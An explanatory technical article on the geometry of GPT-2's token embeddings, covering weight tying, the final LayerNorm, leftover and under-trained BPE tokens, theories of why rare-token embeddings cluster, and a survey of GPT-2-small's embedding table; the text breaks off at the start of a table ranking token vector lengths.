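# How GPT-2's token embeddings relate to one another, and why very rare tokens are exceptions

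## GPT-2's token embeddings and their two uses

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and single bytes, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes. For each token, the model stores one list of numbers, called the token embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version, GPT-2-small, and 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-xl. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings.

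Researchers who compared GPT-2's token embeddings with one another found strong regularities. The simplest is that nearly every token's embedding has a larger dot product, a measure of how well two vectors match, with itself than with any other token's embedding. A small group of tokens are exceptions, and many of them are strings that hardly appeared in GPT-2's training text. Understanding these exceptions requires knowing how GPT-2 uses its embeddings and how such strings got into its vocabulary.

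### From text to a probability

Take the text "Tokenization is". GPT-2's tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into tokens, turns "Tokenization" into tokens 30,642 and 1,634, and " is" (leading space included) into token 318, as in the demonstration in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, fits the whole computation into 174 lines. For the last token of the text it runs like this:

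1. Look up row 318 of the table of token embeddings and add a position embedding, a learned vector for the token's place in the text: x = e₃₁₈ + p.
2. Send x through 12 blocks. Each contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their result to x and leave the rest of x in place.
3. Apply the final LayerNorm, which centres and rescales x and then adjusts each coordinate: h = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + 0.00001) + b. The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors of 768 numbers each.
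4. Compute a raw score, or logit, for every token j in the vocabulary: zⱼ = eⱼ · h.
5. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function: pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The eⱼ in step 4 come from the same table as the e₃₁₈ in step 1. GPT-2 therefore uses each row both to represent a token in its input and to score that token as a candidate for the next token.

The dot in step 4 is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), then u · v = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so u and v both have length √25 = 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine, 24/25 = 0.96, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. Doubling v to get w = (8, 6) leaves the cosine with u at 0.96 but raises the dot product to 48, well above u's dot product with itself, 25. A token's embedding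 can therefore have a larger dot product with a long vector than with itself, even though the long vector points in a different direction. Much of what follows about self-matches depends on this.

### One table instead of two

A model can also use separate tables for input and output. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended sharing one table, called weight tying, for the recurrent networks of the time. They reasoned that a network should react similarly to synonyms, so synonyms should have similar input rows, and that it should give interchangeable words similar scores, so those words should have similar output rows. In one of their tests, tying cut a large model from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its perplexity on test text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) from 78.4 to 74.3. The tied model did worse on the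 training text, which they took as a sign of less overfitting.

The saving matters most for small models. GPT-2-small's table has 50,257 × 768 entries, or about 38.6 million, which is 31% of the model's 124 million parameters. (The original paper's figure of 117 million was an error, according to OpenAI's README.) In GPT-2-xl the share is about 5%. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) says that tying became standard in transformers such as GPT-2 and BERT, but that untied tables have since become more common in models with several billion parameters. GPT-2's released weights are tied, so Hugging Face's model library keeps tying on by default. Each token therefore has one vector for both input and output, and training shapes it mostly through the output side.

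### The final LayerNorm changes the output side

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-2's output step is just the embedding table turned on its side. It isn't quite. Write x̂ for the centred and rescaled vector in step 3, before gain and bias. Then

zⱼ = eⱼ · (g ⊙ x̂ + b) = (g ⊙ eⱼ) · x̂ + eⱼ · b.

Token j's logit is therefore the dot product of x̂ with g ⊙ eⱼ, the embedding with each coordinate multiplied by the gain, plus a constant, eⱼ · b, that is the same in every context. GPT-2's code has no separate output bias, but this constant acts as one.

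The gain can change which tokens match. In the earlier example of u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), u matches itself slightly better than it matches v, 25 against 24. With a gain of (2, 0.5), the effective output embeddings become (6, 2) and (8, 1.5), so u now scores 26 with its own and 30 with v's, although neither stored row has changed. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting such models, merges the gain with the matrix that follows it when loading a model. *Further comments*, a set of notes on the library by its developer, argues that it never makes sense to think of the two as separate objects. Multiplying the raw table by itself is a legitimate way to measure the table, but it only approximates GPT-2's output step.

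### What softmax ignores

Adding the same vector c to every output embedding doesn't change the output probabilities. Each logit becomes (eⱼ + c) · h = zⱼ + c · h, and since c · h is the same for every token, the factor exp(c · h) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses this to subtract the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, from the output table during training. This makes the average logit zero without changing the probabilities or the loss.

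That is exact in theory, but very large logits lose precision in a computer. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The token with the highest logit should get a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if rounding turns 128.5 into 128.

Because GPT-2's weights are tied, adding c to the table also changes the inputs to the first block and, in general, every later computation. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) lists tied embeddings, weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) and finite precision among the ways a common shift can matter, even though it has no effect through the softmax loss itself. In principle, subtracting c from all 1,024 position embeddings would restore the inputs exactly, because step 1 adds a position embedding to every token embedding. The centroid's location therefore depends partly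 on how training happened to divide a shared vector between the token and position tables.

A common shift can, however, change how embeddings compare with one another. Adding (10, 0) to u and v gives (13, 4) and (14, 3). If only the output copies move, the original u scores 55 with the shifted u and 54 with the shifted v, the same gap of one as before. If both copies move, as they must in a tied table, the shifted u scores 185 with itself and 194 with the shifted v. Because u now scores higher with v than with itself, any claim about which embeddings "match" has to specify whether the centroid has been subtracted.

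### How the vocabulary acquired useless tokens

GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method adapted to language. BPE starts with small units, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues started from the 256 possible bytes so that the model could represent any string. Those bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text token make a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The researchers also barred merges between different categories of character, because plain BPE had used separate vocabulary slots for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They made an exception for spaces, which allows tokens such as " is". The rule still allows long runs of letters to merge into one token, and usernames and programmers' variable names are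 often such runs.

BPE never deletes a token from its vocabulary, so it can produce leftovers, tokens that no longer occur in the text. Suppose a text contains the Reddit username " TheNitromeFan" a thousand times and " TheNitrome" nowhere else. BPE first builds " TheNitrome", which then occurs a thousand times. The next merge creates " TheNitromeFan", which replaces every " TheNitrome" and reduces its count to zero. The shorter token keeps its place in the vocabulary and its row in the embedding table. GPT-2 numbers merged tokens in order of creation, so the two have consecutive numbers, 42,089 for " TheNitrome" and 42,090 for " TheNitromeFan".

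Leftovers are still common in newer tokenizers. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for them with the ratio F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is the number of times a token appears on its own in the finished tokenization and F₂ is the number of times longer tokens built from it appear. A low ratio alone would also flag useful pieces such as the prefix "re", so they also require a token's neighbours on at least one side to be predictable. For example, "includ" is almost always followed by "e", "ing" or "ed". They found that about 4 to 10% of the English tokens in six newer tokenizers are leftovers by this test, but they did not examine GPT-2's tokenizer.

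Other tokens are whole strings that appeared very often in one odd source. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, an attempt to trace the strangest tokens in the vocabulary, links "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" to the page code of an online shop, where it was listed among a dress's attributes. Several usernames come from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. Tokenizers for programming code have the same problem. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports tokens such as "HPFHIRConstants" that occur in only one project. Some of them are among the first 5,000 merges, alongside ordinary word fragments like "verride".

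GPT-2 has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, uses only 243 of them, as Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a survey of many models' vocabularies. The other thirteen tokens therefore cannot occur in valid text. Land and Bartolo also found that the tokens for ASCII control characters, including tab and carriage return but not newline, appear untrained in GPT-2, which suggests that OpenAI removed these characters from the training text.

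The problem is worse when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-J, an independent model, uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on other text. Land and Bartolo took the 999 most suspicious tokens in each model and tried to make the model repeat them. GPT-2-xl failed to repeat 67, and GPT-J failed to repeat 200. It is less clear whether GPT-2 itself had this mismatch. Radford and colleagues don't mention separate text for the tokenizer, but they do describe removing duplicates and cleaning the training text. If the tokenizer was trained before those steps, either one could have removed some of the repetitive text it had seen.

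### Rare, or never seen

Land and Bartolo call tokens "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that they never occurred in training, and use "under-trained" more broadly. This distinction is hard to apply to GPT-2 because OpenAI never released its training text, WebText, which consisted of slightly over 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. Token counts come instead from OpenWebText, a public re-creation. Neel Nanda, who researches the internals of language models, counted 99 vocabulary tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, plus many that occur only in tiny niches.

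*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports a later search of the same text. For individual tokens, it gives the number of archive files, out of 20,610, that contain the token at least once. Each file holds many web pages.

| Token | Number in vocabulary | Files containing it |
|---|---|---|
| " behavi" | 6,598 | 65 |
| " behaviour" | 9,172 | 20,497 |
| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |
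| "oreAnd" | 40,219 | 3 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 40,241 | 0 |
| "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 40,242 | 1 |
| "Nitrome" | 42,066 | 8 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 0 |

" practition" is rare, but GPT-2 very probably trained on it. Most of its 13 appearances are in misspellings and odd forms such as "practitioning". The tokenizer applies merges in the order BPE learned them, so in " practitionerr" the early merge "err" joins the last three letters before " practitioner" can form, leaving " practition" as a token. " TheNitrome" has no known occurrences. Its absence from OpenWebText is good evidence, but not proof, that it was also absent from WebText, whereas the thirteen impossible bytes were almost certainly absent.

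File counts can also overstate how much GPT-2 could learn about a token. A 64-character run of "ÃÂ", produced by repeated encoding errors, occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always in text from archive.org. That count is not especially low, but GPT-2 would have seen the token in very little variety of context.

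## 2018–2022: How training drives rare tokens together

Researchers knew before GPT-2 that word vectors share a common direction and that their layout depends on word frequency. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied vectors from older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn one vector per word from the words that occur near it. In every collection they tested, the average vector had a sizeable length, whereas it would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. For the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the average vector has length 0.69, while individual vectors typically have length 2.04.

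Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector and found that about 10 of the 300 dimensions held a disproportionate share of the remaining variation. A word's position along the top two directions depended strongly on its frequency. Removing the average and the top two or three directions usually made the similarities between vectors match human judgements of word similarity more closely. GloVe's score on a set of rare words rose from 46.4 to 52.0 (a rank correlation times 100), though its score on one older test fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

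They also used a measure of evenness that later studies adopted. For a vector a of length 1, let Z(a) = Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · a), where eⱼ is the vector for word j and the sum covers all words. If the word vectors are spread evenly around the origin, Z(a) is about the same for every a. The measure, I, is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest, so 1 means perfectly even. GloVe scored 0.065 before the deletions and 0.6 after.

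Mu and Viswanath described this layout but did not trace it to individual training steps. For a model like GPT-2, the training loss explains fairly directly why rare tokens should end up together.

### The gradient for one embedding

At each position in the training text, the loss is L = −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. Written in logits, this is L = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). Its slope with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ, minus 1 if j is the target. Since zⱼ = eⱼ · h, the gradient for token j's output embedding is

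- (pⱼ − 1) h, if j is the target;
- pⱼ h, if it is not.

Gradient descent moves each embedding against its gradient, so the target's embedding moves toward the final state h, and every other embedding moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave its token. An ordinary token's embedding settles where these pulls and pushes balance.

In a tied table, a token's embedding also receives a gradient from the input side whenever the token occurs in the text. A token that never occurs receives neither this gradient nor the pull toward final states, so its embedding changes only through pushes away from final states and through weight decay, if the training uses it.

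### A token that never appears

A simple example is a model with two contexts, whose final states, (2, 1) and (2, −1), average to (2, 0). Token A, with embedding (0, 1), always follows the first context, and token B, with embedding (0, −1), always follows the second. Tokens C and D never appear, and their embeddings start in opposite directions, at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). To keep the arithmetic short, the embeddings of A and B stay fixed and the learning rate is 1, far larger than a real one.

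In the first context the four logits are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and softmax gives C a probability of 0.31. In the second context C gets 0.11. Its average gradient is (0.31 × (2, 1) + 0.11 × (2, −1)) / 2 = (0.42, 0.10), so C moves from (0, 0.5) to (−0.42, 0.40). Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps taken | C | D | Cosine of C and D | C's dot product with the average final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
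| 0 | (0, 0.50) | (0, −0.50) | −1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.42, 0.40) | (−0.42, −0.40) | 0.05 | −0.84 |
| 2 | (−0.65, 0.36) | (−0.65, −0.36) | 0.54 | −1.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.33) | (−0.81, −0.33) | 0.71 | −1.62 |

After three steps the two unseen tokens point in similar directions, although all they have in common is that neither appears in the text. The steps shrink because the push is proportional to the token's probability, but that probability never reaches zero.

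Every step here pushes C away from the average final state, h̄, because both final states have a positive dot product with it. In general, one context changes eⱼ · h̄ by −η pⱼ (h · h̄), where η is the learning rate. If a context's final state had a negative dot product with h̄, it would push the token toward h̄ instead. How strongly unseen tokens cluster therefore depends on how much the final states have in common.

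### When the push has no end

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) developed this mechanism into a theory in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained an English–German translation transformer that used the same embedding table for input and output, and found that almost every pair of its word embeddings had a positive cosine. In a two-dimensional projection, word2vec's vectors surrounded the origin (their average is not zero, but it is only about a third as long as a typical vector), while the translation model's embeddings lay in a narrow cone. They called this narrowing "representation degeneration".

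The proof starts with a token that never appears and holds every other parameter fixed. The loss then depends on the token's embedding w only through the average of log(exp(hᵢ · w) + Cᵢ), where hᵢ is the final state in context i and Cᵢ collects the contributions of all the other tokens. Lowering hᵢ · w lowers the loss in context i. Suppose some direction v, such as (−1, 0) in the example above, has a negative dot product with every final state. Moving w along v then lowers the loss in every context, no matter how far w has already moved, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

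Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final states, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin. If the hull contained the origin, some weighted average of the final states would be zero. The same weighted average of their dot products with v would also be zero, so the dot products couldn't all be negative.

The final LayerNorm makes it very likely that the hull excludes the origin. In GPT-2's notation, h = g ⊙ x̂ + b, and the coordinates of x̂ always sum to zero because LayerNorm has subtracted their mean. Dividing each coordinate of h by its gain and adding up gives

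Σₖ hₖ/gₖ = Σₖ x̂ₖ + Σₖ bₖ/gₖ = Σₖ bₖ/gₖ.

The right-hand side is the same for every text, so all possible final states lie on one flat surface. This surface does not pass through the origin unless Σₖ bₖ/gₖ is zero, which nothing in training enforces. Moving a token's embedding along the vector with coordinates 1/gₖ changes its logit by the same amount in every context. For an unseen token, moving the embedding one way along this vector can therefore lower the logit everywhere.

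This shows that such a direction exists, but its effect may be small. If Σₖ bₖ/gₖ is tiny, an embedding has to move far along this direction before its logits change noticeably. Training pushes rare tokens' embeddings strongly in a common direction only if the final states share a substantial component.

### From unseen to rare

Real tokens mostly do appear, and weight decay prevents infinite lengths. Gao and colleagues therefore split the loss for a rare token into two parts: sentences without the token, with weight 1 − ε, and sentences containing it, with weight ε. They showed that the best embedding for the whole loss lies within a distance of

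√(4εB / (α − ε(α + β)))

of the best embedding for the first part alone, provided that ε < α/(α + β). Here α is the least curvature of the first part, B bounds the size of the second part, and β bounds how far the second part can curve downward. With all three equal to 1 and a token that occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, the distance is at most 0.02. Two rare tokens are absent from almost the same set of sentences, so their best embeddings should be close to each other.

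The bound depends heavily on α. If α is only 0.01, the same token's bound grows to 0.20. A loss that keeps falling out to infinity, as in the unseen case, lacks the curvature the theorem requires, so something like weight decay has to supply it. The proof also leaves out feedback, since a real model's final states change while the embeddings move. The theory makes it plausible that rare tokens cluster, but it doesn't predict how tightly in a particular model.

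Gao and colleagues extended the idea to most of the vocabulary, pointing out that even "is" made up only about 1% of their data. That seems too strong. Each push on "is" is weighted by the probability the model gives it, which a trained model keeps low where "is" doesn't fit, and the pulls on "is" are frequent enough to balance the pushes.

 A common word is therefore in a very different position from an unseen one, even though both are usually not the target.

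### A narrow cone or a shifted cloud

Cosines depend on where the origin is. The points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) surround the origin evenly. If we add (10, 0) to each, every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98, although the distances between the points haven't changed. Embeddings can likewise appear to lie in a narrow cone simply because they have all shifted by the same vector.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, found that much of the reported degeneration is a common shift of this kind. Adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the shift is less harmful than it seemed to Gao and colleagues, who worried that a narrow cone would limit what a model can express. On the output side, only the narrowing that remains after subtracting the centroid can restrict predictions.

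Under plain gradient descent, gradients from the output side don't move the centroid of the embeddings. At every position, they push all tokens except the target in the same direction, −h, but the target's pull in the opposite direction exactly cancels those pushes. Summed over the vocabulary, the gradients are (Σⱼ pⱼ − 1) h = 0, because the probabilities sum to 1. Many embeddings can still drift one way while a few frequent ones move further the other way. Moving the centroid requires something else, such as gradients from the input side of a tied table, or Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales the update of each number separately.

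The distinction also matters for proposed remedies. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine between embeddings, which raised their translation model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 27.3 to 28.4. But in 2020, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty isn't enough, because degeneration remains likely under certain conditions.

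### Freezing the rare tokens

The narrow cone includes common tokens as well as the rare ones the theory concerns. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether rare tokens cause the rest to degenerate. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia, and sorted its 44,256 distinct tokens by frequency into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. Early in training, the rare group separated from the other two, which began to degenerate afterwards.

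That order could be a coincidence, so in one run they froze the rare tokens' embeddings at their random starting values. The evenness measure I for the frequent group alone rose from 0.426 to 0.840. This figure excludes the rare embeddings, so they can't have raised it directly. In other runs they froze the rare embeddings only for a while. Whenever they began training these embeddings, the evenness of the rare group dropped steeply, and then the evenness of the frequent group fell too.

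Yu and colleagues next divided the gradient for a rare token's embedding into three parts:

- (a) the pull toward final states where this token is the target;
- (b) the push away from final states where the target is a token outside the rare group;
- (c) the push away from final states where the target is another rare token.

They kept part (a) in every run, since without it a token can't learn where it belongs, and switched off the others selectively. Removing only part (c) changed little. Leaving part (b) on made perplexity on rare tokens almost ten times as high as switching it off, and lowered the evenness of the table. The main runs compare as follows:

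| Training | Perplexity, frequent | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, rare | Perplexity, all | Evenness I, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.58 | 224.24 | 813.76 | 20.77 | 0.293 |
| Rare embeddings frozen | 16.48 | 233.92 | 3,017.53 | 20.78 | 0.739 |
| Without part (c) | 16.61 | 220.07 | 645.24 | 20.76 | 0.317 |

The cause is thus the push in ordinary contexts, the same push that moved C and D in the small example. It is less clear how the rare embeddings then affect the frequent ones, but the effect may come through the final states. Once the rare tokens share a direction, the model can lower all their probabilities together by giving every final state a component in the opposite direction. Training pulls frequent tokens toward those final states, so the frequent tokens would acquire that component too. The freezing experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't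 test it separately from others.

Making the embedding table much more even hardly changed overall perplexity in any of these runs, partly because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

### What the push does to meaning

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues scaled down the harmful pushes according to how rarely a token had appeared in recent training steps. To test this, they trained a model with GPT-2-medium's 24-layer architecture from scratch on WikiText-103. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 438.67 to 75.39, and evenness rose from 0.377 to 0.813. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

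The change is easiest to see in the tokens' nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. After ordinary training, the five nearest neighbours of "Werewolf" were "ASUS", "riet", "480", "nuclear" and "ATCH". After the modified training, with its weaker pushes, they were "Creature", "Nightmare", "Bride", "Sneak" and "Sniper". The neighbours of "policymakers" included tokens such as "Steam" and "includ" after ordinary training, and "politicians" and "economists" after the modified training. Ordinary training can therefore leave a rare token in a position that reflects its rarity more than its meaning.

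These experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but they don't give its size in the token embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as 16.58 against 16.48, may be noise. WikiText-103 is also far smaller than WebText, and the rare group included ordinary words such as "homepage", which GPT-2 would have seen many times. The evenness measure, I, also doesn't distinguish a narrow cone from a common shift. Adding a vector c to every embedding multiplies Z(a) by exp(c · a), so shifting a perfectly even cloud by a vector of length 0.5 lowers I from 1 to exp(−1), or 0.37, without narrowing the cloud.

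### Measurements of GPT-2's hidden states

One well-known measurement from OpenAI's GPT-2 concerns its hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for words in context, rather than its token embeddings. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports that in the 12-layer model, the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer.

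These numbers describe hidden states, not the embedding table. A hidden state changes with the surrounding text, whereas a token's embedding is fixed. Two hidden states can have a cosine similarity near 1 while the embeddings of the same two tokens are far apart. Ethayarajh also sampled occurrences of words, so common words counted more often, and left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts. In a survey of the table, each token counts once, including tokens that never occur.

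The measurement still matters for the embedding table, because the final states determine the direction of the pushes. If nearly all final states point the same way, nearly every context pushes an unseen token in one direction. Ethayarajh's result for the last layer suggests that this is nearly true of GPT-2, at least after training.

Researchers separately dispute why hidden states align. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found similar alignment in models whose training objectives shouldn't suffer directly from the rare-token problem, and in transformers trained on data other than text. They traced part of the alignment to attention layers, which compare vectors that drift along a shared direction during training, allowing sharper attention patterns. They also found that alignment can occur without the representations drifting,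 so a common shift cannot explain every case.

Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger models in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, have evenly spread representations. Alignment is therefore common in transformers but not inevitable, and its strength has to be measured in each model.

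## December 2021: The layout of GPT-2-small's embeddings

The theory of rare tokens predicts how embeddings should move during training, but only measuring the released weights can show where GPT-2's embeddings ended up. In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, surveyed GPT-2-small to see how much could be learned from the weights alone. The survey covered the embedding table and the LayerNorm gains, but not the attention layers, MLPs or hidden states. It came out later with little editing and consists mostly of plots, so several of its findings were not quantified until other researchers measured the same table.

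Much of the survey looks at the 768 coordinates one at a time, which needs justification because attention layers and MLPs don't favor individual coordinates. They multiply whole vectors by matrices, so if someone rotated the embedding space and adjusted those matrices to match, the layers would compute the same results. The LayerNorm gain breaks this symmetry because it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. Training can adjust the gain to scale a single coordinate, but not a direction that mixes several, so individual coordinates can acquire their own roles.

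### A large common direction

Some coordinates are systematically high or low across the whole vocabulary, so the centroid lies well away from zero. Its length can be estimated from figures in *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023), a geometric study of the same model. Embeddings have an average length of 3.96, and subtracting the centroid m from an embedding e leaves a vector r = e − m whose cosine with e is about 0.85. Because the vectors r average to zero, they are at right angles to m on average, so the cosine between e and r is roughly |r|/|e|. By Pythagoras, |m| is about √(1 − 0.85²) × 3.96, or 2.1. The centroid is thus a little over half as long as a typical embedding, compared with about a third for the word2vec vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied.

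The survey found the same common direction using singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the table into three matrices, E = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions. The first is the direction along which the embeddings have the largest average squared dot product, and each later column is the direction with the largest average among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. S holds the strength of each direction, and multiplying a token's entry in U by that strength gives the token's position along the direction.

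The points (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) show how SVD treats a cloud that isn't centred on the origin. Their average squared coordinate is 100.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the first singular direction is horizontal and points at the centroid, (10, 0). Subtracting the centroid makes the two directions equally strong, so the first direction of the uncentred points mostly reflects the cloud's position rather than its shape.

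The first singular direction of GPT-2-small's token embeddings is almost exactly the direction of their centroid. Based on Molina's figures, the centroid accounts for about 28% of the embeddings' average squared length, while an even spread over 768 directions would give each direction about 0.13%. Every token's embedding has a component of the same sign along this direction. Much of the similarity between GPT-2's token embeddings therefore comes from the common shift that Biś, Podkorytov and Liu described.

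### Tokens with and without a leading space

Along the second and third singular directions, the tokens form two clusters, one of tokens that begin with a space, such as " is", and one of tokens that don't. GPT-2's tokenizer often has two tokens for the same word, one with the space and one without, and they have similar embeddings, presumably because they mean the same thing.

The division may be this broad because almost every prediction involves it. The next token usually begins with a space after a complete word but not in the middle of one. If the embeddings of all space-initial tokens share a component, the final state can raise or lower all their logits together. The survey didn't test this explanation.

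The clusters are also offset along the centroid's direction. Tokens with a leading space lie less far along it than tokens without one, so their vectors are shorter on average. This difference in length affects self-matches.

### Sharing space with the position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position embeddings to token embeddings, so the two tables share the same 768 coordinates. The survey found that the position embeddings vary strongly from one position to the next in one group of coordinates and stay close to zero in the rest.

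Token embeddings tend to vary less in the position group than elsewhere, which makes position easier to read. If a coordinate were 0.3 for every token, later layers could treat the 0.3 as a constant, and the rest would come from position alone. But a constant of zero would work equally well, and in many of these coordinates the tokens' average is far from zero. The position embeddings average close to zero. The survey did not explain the tokens' offset, and described as confusing the large overlap between the centroid, which seemed important to the model, and the coordinates used for position.

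Looking at directions instead of coordinates removes part of the difficulty. Two vectors can use the same coordinates and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Yedidia (2023) found in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* that three directions account for 90% of the variation among GPT-2-small's position embeddings, which trace out a helix as the position increases. When the token and position embeddings are plotted together, the token embeddings are concentrated away from those three directions. Gibson (2025) reports in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that the largest cosine between any token embedding and any position embedding is only 0.15, and that it involves a glitch token, one that makes a model behave oddly.

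The centroid can therefore overlap with many of the position coordinates while hardly pointing along the helix. This explains how the overlap can be harmless, but not why training produced it. It may partly be an accident of how training split a shared vector between the two tables.

LayerNorm gains also differ for the position coordinates. The gain before the first attention layer scales most of them down, whereas the gains in later layers stand out for only a few unusual coordinates.

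### Three possible records of frequency

One of those unusual coordinates is number 138. The LayerNorms before the MLPs in many layers give it a very large gain, although position embeddings hardly use it. Its values vary more from token to token than those of most coordinates, and they follow the frequency of the token in three ways:

- They tend to be higher for tokens with low numbers in the vocabulary, which BPE created early.
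- They tend to be higher for tokens with high counts in OpenWebText.
- They tend to be higher for tokens with short vectors.

Most coordinates show no such relation to length. Number 137, for example, doesn't.

A few groups of tokens don't fit the trend with OpenWebText counts, including fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of dragons from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The most likely reason is that WebText and OpenWebText contained these strings in different amounts, or that their makers processed the text differently. If so, coordinate 138 may reflect token counts in GPT-2's training data better than OpenWebText does, but nobody can check this without WebText.

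The second candidate is length. More common tokens have shorter embeddings on average, a relation that the survey showed without giving its strength. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, later supplied a number. They compared each token's count in OpenWebText with the variance of the 768 numbers in its embedding and found a rank correlation of −0.63. For this table, variance is nearly the same thing as squared length. The exact relation is

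|e|² = 768 × (variance + mean²),

where the mean is the average of the embedding's own 768 numbers. Molina found that subtracting this mean leaves an embedding's direction almost unchanged, so the second term is tiny and ranking tokens by variance is practically the same as ranking them by length.

A correlation of −0.63 is substantial, but frequency still accounts for only about 40% of the variation in length rank (0.63² = 0.40). The differences in length are also modest. Kamoda and colleagues give a variance of 0.19, so the standard deviation is 0.44, or 11% of the average length.

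The third candidate is a token's position along the centroid's direction. The longest and shortest vectors tend to lie at the extremes of this direction, and coordinate 138 contributes a lot to it. Both facts hold partly by construction. A token's squared length includes the square of its component along the centroid, so tokens with a large component tend to be long. Far more tokens have negative values in coordinate 138 than positive ones, so the centroid is negative there, and a rare token's low value in that coordinate increases its component along the centroid.

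Rare tokens thus tend to be low in coordinate 138, long, and far along the centroid's direction, but how closely the three candidates agree is less clear. The survey calls the relation between coordinate 138 and length only partial and gives no correlations between any two of the three. It also doesn't check whether long vectors lie further along the centroid's direction than their length alone would explain. Its author noted the missing numbers when publishing it, but didn't rerun the old code. Kamoda and colleagues' figure of −0.63 for the relation between length and frequency fills one of these gaps.

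The embeddings' directions, as well as their lengths, must contain some information about token frequency. Kamoda and colleagues applied LayerNorm's rescaling directly to the token embeddings, which made their lengths practically equal. They then examined the part of each first-layer attention score that depends only on the token receiving attention. In one of the layer's 12 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), this part still had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token counts, so rarer tokens receive more attention there, other things being equal. In another head, the correlation was −0.31.

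Coordinate 138 may hold part of that information, but it doesn't determine which tokens have similar embeddings. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and removed the coordinates that contributed most to their average cosine similarity. At GPT-2's embedding layer, the similarities without the top coordinate still accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the original similarities, and removing the top five only lowered this to 99.6%. In the model's last layer, removing five coordinates lowered it to 23.2%. Similarity between embeddings is therefore spread over many coordinates, while a few coordinates explain much of the similarity in the last layer. Because the tokens came from running text, this test is weak evidence about tokens that almost never occur.

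### What the longest and shortest vectors are

Molina listed the tokens at both ends of the length ranking. He also ranked the tokens in three other ways that account for the final LayerNorm. The first multiplies each embedding by the gain g before measuring its length, the second adds the bias score, e · b, to the plain length, and the third does both.

| Ranking | Five highest | Five lowest, starting with the lowest |
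|---|---|---|
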